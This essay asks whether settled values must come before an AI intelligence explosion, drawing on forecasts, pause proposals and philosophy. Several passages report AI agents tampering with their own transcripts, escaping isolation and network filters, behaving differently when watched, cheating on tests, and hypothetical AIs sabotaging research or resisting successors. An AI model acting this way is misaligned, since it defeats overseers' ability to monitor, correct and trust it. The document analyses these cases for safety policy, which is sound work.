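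When recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated what AI can do on tests. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised her predictions about software agents after only a month because they were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

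Forecasts about the wider world have erred in the other direction. When AI Futures graded *AI 2027* in August 2026, it found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. AI was less prominent in public opinion than the group had expected, and as far as the group could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario. Even so, Kokotajlo's record is better than most. Astral Codex Ten says that his 2021 post about the years to 2026 could almost pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the period. But people now listen to him partly because that post did well, and many others who made detailed predictions in 2021 got them wrong and attracted no such attention.

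## Arguments that values should be settled first

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, people have very little time left to decide what it should value. On the prudential reading of "precondition", they ought to decide before they let the self-improvement loop run. People who hold this view don't have to think that a Singularity without good values is impossible. They worry because they think it is possible. Their argument has four steps:

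1. A fast intelligence explosion leaves people little time to notice mistakes and correct them.
2. Flawed AI systems can pass their flaws on to the systems they help to build.
3. The result may be irreversible.
4. So the values of these systems have to be right before the explosion begins.

### Testing the steps

An intelligence explosion would, almost by definition, leave institutions little time to respond. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a legislature that took a year to pass a law would face systems a decade of today's progress ahead of those it had first debated. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

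Defences can speed up too, though unevenly. Chan and colleagues expect that in cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Settling an AI's values looks more like vaccination, because people have to deliberate and AI can't do all of that for them.

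The claim about inherited flaws is plausible but has less evidence. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. An AI that writes the training code, produces the data and grades the results would have plenty of opportunity to do this. Flaws could also spread unintentionally. For example, an AI grader that mistakes confident answers for correct ones will train its successor to sound confident. As people do less of the research, they get fewer chances to notice such problems and may lose the expertise to fix them.

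The Hugging Face intrusion offers indirect evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had told roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Tampering with records that people use for oversight is worrying, but it is not the same as reshaping a successor.

A company can also catch flaws by testing each new model before letting it do research, but only if the tests are reliable. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that behaves well in tests may therefore be doing so because it knows people are watching.

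Whether the result would be irreversible depends on what goes wrong. A company can withdraw a rude or careless model and train it again. It can't easily do that once a system has copied itself onto computers the company doesn't control, or once somebody has used the system to seize power. In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, about as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. People could recover from that, but not from human extinction, which Chan and colleagues mention as the extreme case.

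Ord adds a reason to expect the worse sort of mistake in a fast intelligence explosion. If each release is a much bigger jump than the last, society has no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

The final step doesn't follow from the other three. They support having some protection in place beforehand, but that protection could be a secure laboratory, slower development or a ban rather than correct values. They also don't show that reliability would be insufficient. If the danger is an AI that cheats or escapes, a system that stays within the limits its operators set would be enough.

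Making an AI reliable is not enough if the people who control it are dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could erode the checks on power between states, companies and branches of government. A perfectly reliable AI would make this worse if a would-be dictator controlled it, because it would obey. The case for ethical alignment, rather than just reliability, therefore rests largely on distrust of the people who will give the orders.

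### Constraining values or surroundings

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers distinguished two ways of making a Singularity safer. Internal constraints concern the AI itself, above all its values, while external constraints concern its surroundings, such as what it can reach and who can communicate with it.

Good values might carry over from one generation of AI to the next. If the first systems value human wellbeing and also value building successors that share this aim, each generation has a reason to preserve it. The inheritance that makes flaws dangerous would then work in people's favour. But Chalmers pointed out that people would have less direct control over the values of an AI produced by learning or simulated evolution than over those of one they programmed by hand, and today's systems are all produced by learning.

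Chalmers considered controlling an AI's surroundings through what he called a leakproof Singularity, in which the AI lives inside a simulated world and no information gets in or out. He concluded that complete isolation would defeat its own purpose, because people would learn nothing from a system they couldn't observe, and observing it would let information out. A superintelligence might then use that channel to persuade somebody to release it. He still thought people should build such systems in virtual worlds first, where they can study how an AI behaves before it can affect anything else.

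Events in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment while still far short of superintelligence, although better engineering might have held them. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring some tests of automated AI researchers to be run on air-gapped networks, which are not connected to any other network. Containment gives people time to find out what an AI's values are, but they still have to decide what those values should be, and containment no longer helps once they put the system to use.

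### What the public proposals put first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for stopping the development of advanced AI altogether in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose the goals those systems end up with, and that people would get no second try after failing with a superintelligence. Bostrom (2026) summarises their proposal in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a global ban, enforced by nations, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

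The treaty would have no end date, yet Bostrom notes that the two seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Their case depends on near-certainty of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten may still want a delay, but has to weigh it against the downsides of waiting.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, comes closest to setting a literal precondition. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed by November 2025.

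The first signatories of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" included 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. On this view, a working means of slowing AI has to come first. Deseret News (2026) described the signatories as asking for more, namely that development slow until people can be sure of controlling the models. But The Decoder points out that they don't call for a stop or a pause, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination.

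In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three implicit claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and an option to slow down is a good way to handle the risk. They think governments should begin with measures that would cost little if the risk proved overblown. A government could therefore start preparing without being sure of the first two claims.

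By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, though not a halt. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes today's models are informative enough that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

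His second essay, published on 30 November, turns this into a legislative proposal. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes one of its five principles, an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Under another, regulators could block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for those thresholds.

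Chan and colleagues propose three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. They argue that preparation must happen in advance because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun. They don't say that an explosion must be delayed until the preparations are complete.

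| Proposal | Safety | Control | Public consent | Time | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Required, with broad scientific consensus | Required, with the same consensus | "Strong public buy-in" required | A ban with no fixed end | Not mentioned |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | A reason to want more time | The main worry | Not a condition | An option to slow down later | Not mentioned |
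| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies take enough time to align and safeguard models | Outside evaluators check the companies' work | Society "must have a say", by no stated method | A year or two would help greatly | Alignment with human values is an aim, but not agreement on which values |
| Chan and colleagues | A possible condition for continuing | Monitoring, isolation and ways to pause particular work | Wider consultation is a possible condition | Possible limits on how fast capabilities rise | Not a condition |

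None of the proposals in the table requires agreement on an AI's values. The closest requirement is public buy-in, but people can consent to a rule without agreeing with it. Patients can accept a kidney-allocation rule because they trust how the hospital chose it, even if many would have preferred another. The proposals therefore support "safety and control first" much more than "shared values first".

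### Competitors may not wait

The most common objection is that whoever waits will lose to someone who doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that presses on gains a lead if its rival holds back, and avoids giving the lead away if its rival presses on too. Each company therefore presses on, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

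Rodriguez gives a real example of this. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Companies have sometimes paused on their own, but only briefly.

The dilemma takes this form only if winning is worth something. A company that fully accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's view would expect to gain nothing by finishing first, since its own staff would die with everyone else. People are most tempted to race when they think the danger is serious but survivable, or when they expect a rival's AI to be worse than their own. Better evidence about the risk could therefore weaken the incentive to race, even without a treaty, if the rivals believed it.

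An agreement can also change the incentives, but only if each side can check that the others are keeping to it. This is why evaluators and verification tools come before any limit on progress in these proposals. A regulator could impose such checks on American companies, but they are much harder to impose between states.

Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the slowdown an attempt to curb Chinese AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the United States can slow down without being overtaken, but these restrictions also give Beijing a reason to distrust the offer.

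Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. People who object to a pause because of competition, but would support one that included everyone, accept that waiting would be better and doubt only that people can arrange it. Those who would still object must have another reason, such as the benefits that a delay would postpone.

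### What a delay costs

Bostrom tried to quantify those benefits. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without much better medicine.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

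(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The huge figure for longevity drives this result. If success added only 20 years, making 60 in all, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's model of how long to wait is more relevant. In the model, safety research lowers the risk each year, but people die in the meantime. He assumes that each person has the same 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying every year, which gives an average of 40 years left to live.

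Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and falls by a tenth of its level each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 45%, which improves the odds of a good outcome by five percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an even chance of saving them, so waiting also loses about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better at this stage. After a little over nine years, the risk is down to about 19%, and another year would reduce it by only about two points, which the deaths would cancel out.

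The table gives the best delay for other cases, calculated on the same assumptions.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None |
| 10% of its level | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% of its level | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% of its level | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Amodei's "extra year or two" is well within the range of delays in this table if alignment research is as productive as he believes. An indefinite ban is consistent with the model only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, in which case never launching is best.

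Some of the inputs make delay look too harmful. Bostrom gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model's 2.5% is more than three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most will occur once today's young people are old. A delay of a few years would therefore do much less harm than the model implies.

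In Bostrom's analysis, discounting distant years of life usually lengthens the best delay, and so does giving less weight to the thousandth year of a life than to the fiftieth. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens it, since the old and the sick may not live through a long delay. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system, so in many scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

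*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. He also warns readers of the online version that the analysis omits other important factors. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, nonetheless calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

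The basic model has another gap for an argument about values, because it allows only two outcomes, a long life or immediate death. A world where everyone lived for 1,400 years under an AI with cruel or petty values would count as a success unless someone gave those years a low quality score. People who want to settle values first often worry about that sort of world.

Badly designed pauses carry risks. Bostrom lists many, including work moving to less careful countries, military projects escaping the rules, and a sudden leap in AI capability when the pause ends because chips and algorithms kept improving. *Iron Makes Iron*, an article in an OpenAI employee's personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development but warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to bans on AI progress in fields such as medicine. These are reasons to prefer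 narrow limits, but not reasons to reject waiting itself.

### Correcting values along the way

People rarely get anything important right at the first attempt, so demanding that they do so with an AI's values may seem odd. If progress is gradual, developers can release a model, see where its values are wrong and correct the next one. Amodei himself makes a similar argument. He wants more time with existing models because working with them reveals mistakes nobody could have foreseen.

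Someone who wants values settled first can reply that people can't correct an AI that hides its flaws or resists retraining. But this reply also leaves less to settle in advance, since people would need an AI that is honest about itself and accepts correction, and could leave most other moral questions until later. They would also need to settle who may correct it, because a system that accepts any correction would accept correction from a tyrant.

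Partial agreement of this kind also eases the worry that waiting for agreement may mean waiting forever. The Statement on Superintelligence sets no threshold for "broad scientific consensus" or "strong public buy-in", so opponents of superintelligence could always say that the conditions remain unmet. Amodei avoids this by setting his waiting period at a specific number of days, although an agency could extend it. Bostrom would base the wait on test results, launching soon after good results and waiting longer after bad ones. The tests he imagines can usually distinguish terrible systems from tolerable ones, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

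Neither solution transfers easily to values. No laboratory test can show that people agree, and moral disagreements have lasted for thousands of years. Requiring full agreement would in practice mean a permanent ban. Requiring agreement only on a few limits, or on a fair way of making later decisions, avoids that problem, though people may not be able to agree even on that much.

How much has to be right beforehand depends mainly on how fast AI improves. Suppose people need six months to find a flaw, decide what to do and fix it. The table uses the earlier estimate that better software alone doubles efficiency every 4.5 months at the current pace.

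| Pace of progress | Progress before the correction arrives, at the current pace | Gain in software efficiency meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 6 months | 2.5-fold |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 6-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 5 years | About 10,000-fold |

If AI development continues at its current pace, or even twice that pace, people can correct a flaw while the system in use is still fairly similar to the one that had it. Careful testing and the ability to withdraw a model would deal with many mistakes, and demanding correct values from the start would be excessive. At ten times the pace, several generations of successors would have replaced the flawed system before people corrected it, and what those successors inherited would matter far more than anything people decided afterwards.

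However, the pace is partly a choice, so slowing down can replace some of the foresight that the argument demands. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to work on its successor, so it could complete at most about four to six rounds of self-improvement a year. But each round could still bring a very large jump in capability. To preserve the chance of correcting mistakes, governments would also have to limit the size of these jumps, for example through the monthly caps on capability gains that Ord lists as a possible restriction.

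## Whether the Singularity could be reached without ethical alignment

People who want values settled first worry that an intelligence explosion could happen without good values. If ethical alignment were a causal precondition for the Singularity, this worry would be unfounded, because poor alignment would stop the process before it got there. Those who doubt that alignment is a precondition in this sense usually cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

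### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls the two orthogonal because he pictures them as axes at right angles on a graph, where almost every point is a possible agent. A superintelligence could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

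The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom doesn't claim that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from this claim about possibility to one about likelihood, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. That criticism may be fair for some forecasts of doom, but possibility matters more here because the causal reading is a claim about what can't happen. Even so, a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals might never emerge from the methods engineers actually use.

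Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a formula that scores a system's behaviour and training makes the system better at scoring highly. This works with almost any formula, however pointless the behaviour it rewards. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so collects points. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also come from training on almost any formula. If they couldn't, a system's abilities would place some limits on its goals.

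Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but think the usual case for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. But the claim that superintelligent machines will escape human control, they argue, assumes general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and change them. Someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to see that as a waste of a life. Chess programs have superhuman instrumental ability but threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

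Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both halves of the argument. He seems to be right about the intelligence explosion, which requires systems that are very good at AI research. That research largely means meeting targets such as a higher test score or a cheaper training run, and it doesn't obviously require a system to evaluate whether the targets are worth meeting.

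### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

The opposite view is that a sufficiently intelligent system would also be good. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, calls this inevitable. It treats detecting patterns in logic, beauty and ethics as a single ability. It argues that a system must recognise what is valuable before it can see its own shortcomings, and must see them before it can improve itself. It concludes that a self-improving system couldn't keep destructive goals, and would preserve humanity because it recognised humanity's objective value.

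Much of the evidence in *The Superwisdom Thesis* is about efficiency. Hexagonal cells, as in a honeycomb, divide a surface with the least wall, and any capable designer would discover this. But a weapons factory can use that fact as well as a hospital can. One reader similarly objects that a superintelligence could recognise elegance without valuing it for its own sake. The essay still needs to explain why seeing that a design works well would lead a superintelligence to care about the beings who benefit from it.

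People sometimes become kinder as they learn more, but *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the counterexample of a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined.

Dung reports a more careful argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence that psychopaths' moral failings go together with certain cognitive deficits. This suggests that people learn to respond to facts and to moral considerations together. If machines learn in the same way, developers may be unable to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general problem-solving. Dung reads Railton as arguing that most superintelligences would be moral by default, though Railton doesn't claim that every one would have to be.

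Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as wanting to act on it. A superintelligence could write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Changing that goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so the system would have no reason to do so. One objection is that people change their deepest goals. Dung answers that nobody gives up the basic drives to eat and breathe, and that humans and AI systems may differ here. The first answer is a little weak, because hunger strikers override the drive to eat for the sake of a principle.

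In 2018, Häggström set out an argument that a superintelligence would both know what is right and be motivated to do it. The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first assumption, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards the last, which philosophers call internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because believers in objective moral truth are more likely than others to reject internalism.

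Even philosophers who hold both views can't assume that a superintelligence would act morally. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

Dung holds that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a system can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without particular final goals. Neither Railton nor *The Superwisdom Thesis* shows this. For ethical alignment to be a precondition of an intelligence explosion, the link would also have to hold at the level of skill where a system can do AI research, because moral insight that came only with superintelligence could arrive after the explosion. If somebody did establish such a link, AI systems would meet the precondition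 without any help, and people wouldn't need to settle any values in advance.

### Research by unreliable systems

Poor alignment could still slow the loop for practical reasons. One is that a system that cheats or cuts corners does bad research. Some agents cheated in METR's tests, and an automated laboratory whose agents did the same would produce many false results. If a line of research depends on ten results, each with a 90% chance of being genuine, all ten will be genuine only 35% of the time. Raising each result's chance to 99% increases that figure to 90%.

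People can't check much of this work themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which staff read about 50. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, staff read at most about one record in a million. Standard alignment tests also recently failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned.

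But the loop needs only a narrow kind of reliability. Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix a system that fakes its results, and a system that does honest, excellent experiments could do them for a company with terrible aims. A system with bad goals of its own might also do good research, and so keep the loop running well, for as long as that served those goals. Pistillo and colleagues call one such danger a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation passes its flaws to a more capable successor.

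Companies are also handing more of their research to AI agents without waiting for alignment to be solved. Pistillo and colleagues quote a leading company as admitting that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

### When developers stop

Poor alignment could also stop the loop because people notice it and call a halt. In 2026, companies did this several times.

OpenAI's first pauses followed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Axios reported on them in August, when OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, it announced it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, where models practise tasks.

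OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

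| Announced or reported | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra's release began on 3 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted the run |
| 31 August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's models kept improving through October |
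| By 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead |

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI had resumed at least part of the work it paused in September. Capabilities kept rising throughout, as OpenAI's success rates on research tasks and METR's assessment of Anthropic both showed. Progress might have been faster without the pauses. But OpenAI's pause covered only one kind of training and lasted two weeks, about a tenth of the 4.5 months it has been taking software efficiency to double.

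The known triggers were all cases of unreliability, in which agents went beyond the limits their operators meant to set. None of these pauses was a response to a model that followed its instructions but acted on bad moral values.

For poor alignment to block the Singularity in this way, every capable developer would have to notice the problem and pause development until somebody solved it. A developer has no reason to stop if its model hides its flaws, and it may restart if a rival carries on. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that he and his co-authors tried to write an ending in which people had much longer than two or three months to solve alignment, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. In the hopeful ending they published, the company has only a few months' lead and needs some luck.

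A worse accident than any in 2026 might make governments far more determined, so a long halt is possible. But a halt would be a political decision, and later governments could reverse it.

### An AI that can't align its successor

An AI might also have its own reason not to improve itself. The usual argument about AI risk is that people should worry about building a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI that pursues goals has the same reason to worry about its successor. Salib, a legal scholar, uses words such as "fear" to describe how such a system would act, but his argument doesn't depend on machines having feelings.

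Bostrom had already argued that almost any agent has reason to protect its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops pursuing them. He allowed exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself care about keeping promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

Copying an AI's goal into its successor doesn't remove the problem. An AI that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself would, by building a successor with the same goal, create a stronger rival for the same steel. Giving both systems a single shared score may not work either, because training can instil a goal that only resembles the intended one. Salib describes a real system that developers rewarded for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the system learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it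 went on collecting keys it couldn't use.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib works through all six orders, which lead to four patterns.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognising the risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align its successor |
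| Improving, recognising the risk, aligning | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align |
| Improving, aligning, recognising the risk | Improves without a pause |
| Aligning, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks recognising the risk of building a more capable AI is easier than building one, and that aligning it is hardest. Ordinary filmgoers understand the danger, only a few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AIs will hold back and progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition between AI systems could undermine this restraint, but he thinks they might cooperate more easily than people do, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might also sabotage human research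 to prevent a more capable rival.

Progress hasn't levelled off since Salib wrote the first version of his argument in May 2023, but that isn't a fair test of his prediction. His argument covers systems that pursue their own goals and could improve themselves whatever people wanted, whereas today's systems work on their successors because people tell them to. He accepts that people could push AI past the human level themselves, possibly with narrow tools that have no awareness of any goals. A company whose model refused to help would probably retrain it or use another.

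Even an independent AI could get around the obstacle. It could run on faster chips, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib replies that copies may compete with one another and that a huge speedup could change a system's priorities, though he grants that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also accept a risky successor as the lesser evil. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the more common view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

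Salib's obstacle also gives people little lasting protection. The AI he describes must align its successor with its own goals, and an AI that wants only paperclips may find it easier to check that it has succeeded than one that cares about justice and kindness. In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, misaligned systems have taken over the research and align the next generation to their own goals. Salib hopes that people would solve alignment while the AI waited. If the AI solved it first, the obstacle would be gone and the AI's goals could still be bad.

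### Alignment as a product of the process

People also may not have to complete alignment beforehand, because if AI can speed up AI research, it may speed up alignment research too. Anthropic has tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one, much as people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model typically performs better than its teacher but worse than it would if trained on correct answers. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap between those two levels it closes. In Anthropic's experiment, human researchers closed 23% of the gap and Claude agents closed 97%. In August 2026, the company's automated alignment research also mitigated ten alignment failures.

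The first result is impressive, but it comes from a problem with a clear score. To calculate the gap, the researchers had to know how well the stronger model could do with correct answers. Nobody has correct answers for how an AI should weigh a patient's wishes against the family's. Agents can also cheat to raise a score, so people still have to understand why a winning method works. The ten mitigated failures are harder to interpret, because mitigating a failure may only make it rarer and the count doesn't include failures that nobody found.

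Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction. This saves a great deal of labour, but people must place a lot of trust in the agents. A misaligned agent could approve safety experiments that waste time and computing power. In *AI 2027*, one warning sign inside the company is that its AIs seem to be sabotaging alignment research.

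Alignment research would also have to keep up with capabilities. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. If alignment research became five times faster while capabilities improved ten times faster, people would have less time to solve each problem than they do now, even with AI's help.

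This approach still requires that the first automated researchers already be reliable enough to do honest alignment work, and that people have some way to check that work. People could leave open what later systems should value, but only while they could still change those systems.

### What each route requires

| Possible obstacle or path | Reliability | Ethical alignment | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
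| Intelligence brings moral insight | Not as a separate condition | Yes, but it comes without human effort | No |
| Unreliable systems do poor research | Yes, at research tasks | No | No |
| Developers or governments stop | Enough to satisfy whoever could stop the work | Only if they would stop because of bad values | Only if they insist on public agreement |
| An AI can't align its successor | No, the successor has to serve the AI's own goals | No | No |
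| Alignment comes out of the process | Yes, in the systems doing alignment research | Later, if the research succeeds | Not at the start, but somebody has to choose the values |

Reliability is the only causal precondition of an intelligence explosion with a good argument behind it, and that argument supports only as much reliability as AI research needs. Ethical alignment would be necessary if moral insight came with research ability, but nobody has shown that it does. None of the obstacles makes shared values necessary unless people with the power to stop AI development insist on them.

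Kurzweil's definition somewhat strengthens the case that shared values must come first, because it requires human life to change. Hospitals, courts and schools would probably have to adopt AI systems for that to happen, and they might refuse systems whose values they found unacceptable. But a catastrophe would also transform human life, and it wouldn't need anyone's consent.

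## Whether people can agree on the values

Even if the Singularity could arrive without shared values, people may want to agree on values first, as they should under the prudential reading. How hard that is depends on what they have to agree about.

Robertson's *Our A.I. Alignment Imperative* (2025) is a typical call for shared values. Robertson, a historical biographer, asks developers to build systems that protect "our societal values" and lists 17 of them, from human dignity and truth to beauty and peace. Hardly anyone would reject any of these values, but Robertson doesn't rank them. People who care about both freedom and equality still vote for opposing parties because they disagree about which should give way when the two conflict.

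Robertson concedes that communities weigh basic values differently. He suggests building many AI advisers, each with its own moral outlook, and letting people decide whenever the advisers disagree, but people would still need some way of deciding. His most measurable condition is that funding for alignment must reach at least half of spending on making AI more capable. Otherwise, governments would restrict the deployment of more powerful systems. A country could meet that condition without its people agreeing on how to rank any of the 17 values.

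### Outcomes, prohibitions and procedures

People could agree on what an AI should bring about, on a few things it must never do, or only on a fair way of deciding. These kinds of agreement are very different, as we can see in the kidney example. Suppose a region wants one rule for the AI system that ranks its patients, and its people fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
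|---|---|---|---|
| A | Most years of life gained | Longest wait | Sickest first |
| B | Longest wait | Sickest first | Most years of life gained |
| C | Sickest first | Most years of life gained | Longest wait |

The three groups don't agree on the outcome, and majority voting doesn't settle the disagreement. Groups A and C prefer years gained to the longest wait, A and B prefer the longest wait to sickest first, and B and C prefer sickest first to years gained. Every rule loses to another by two to one, so if the groups vote on two rules at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

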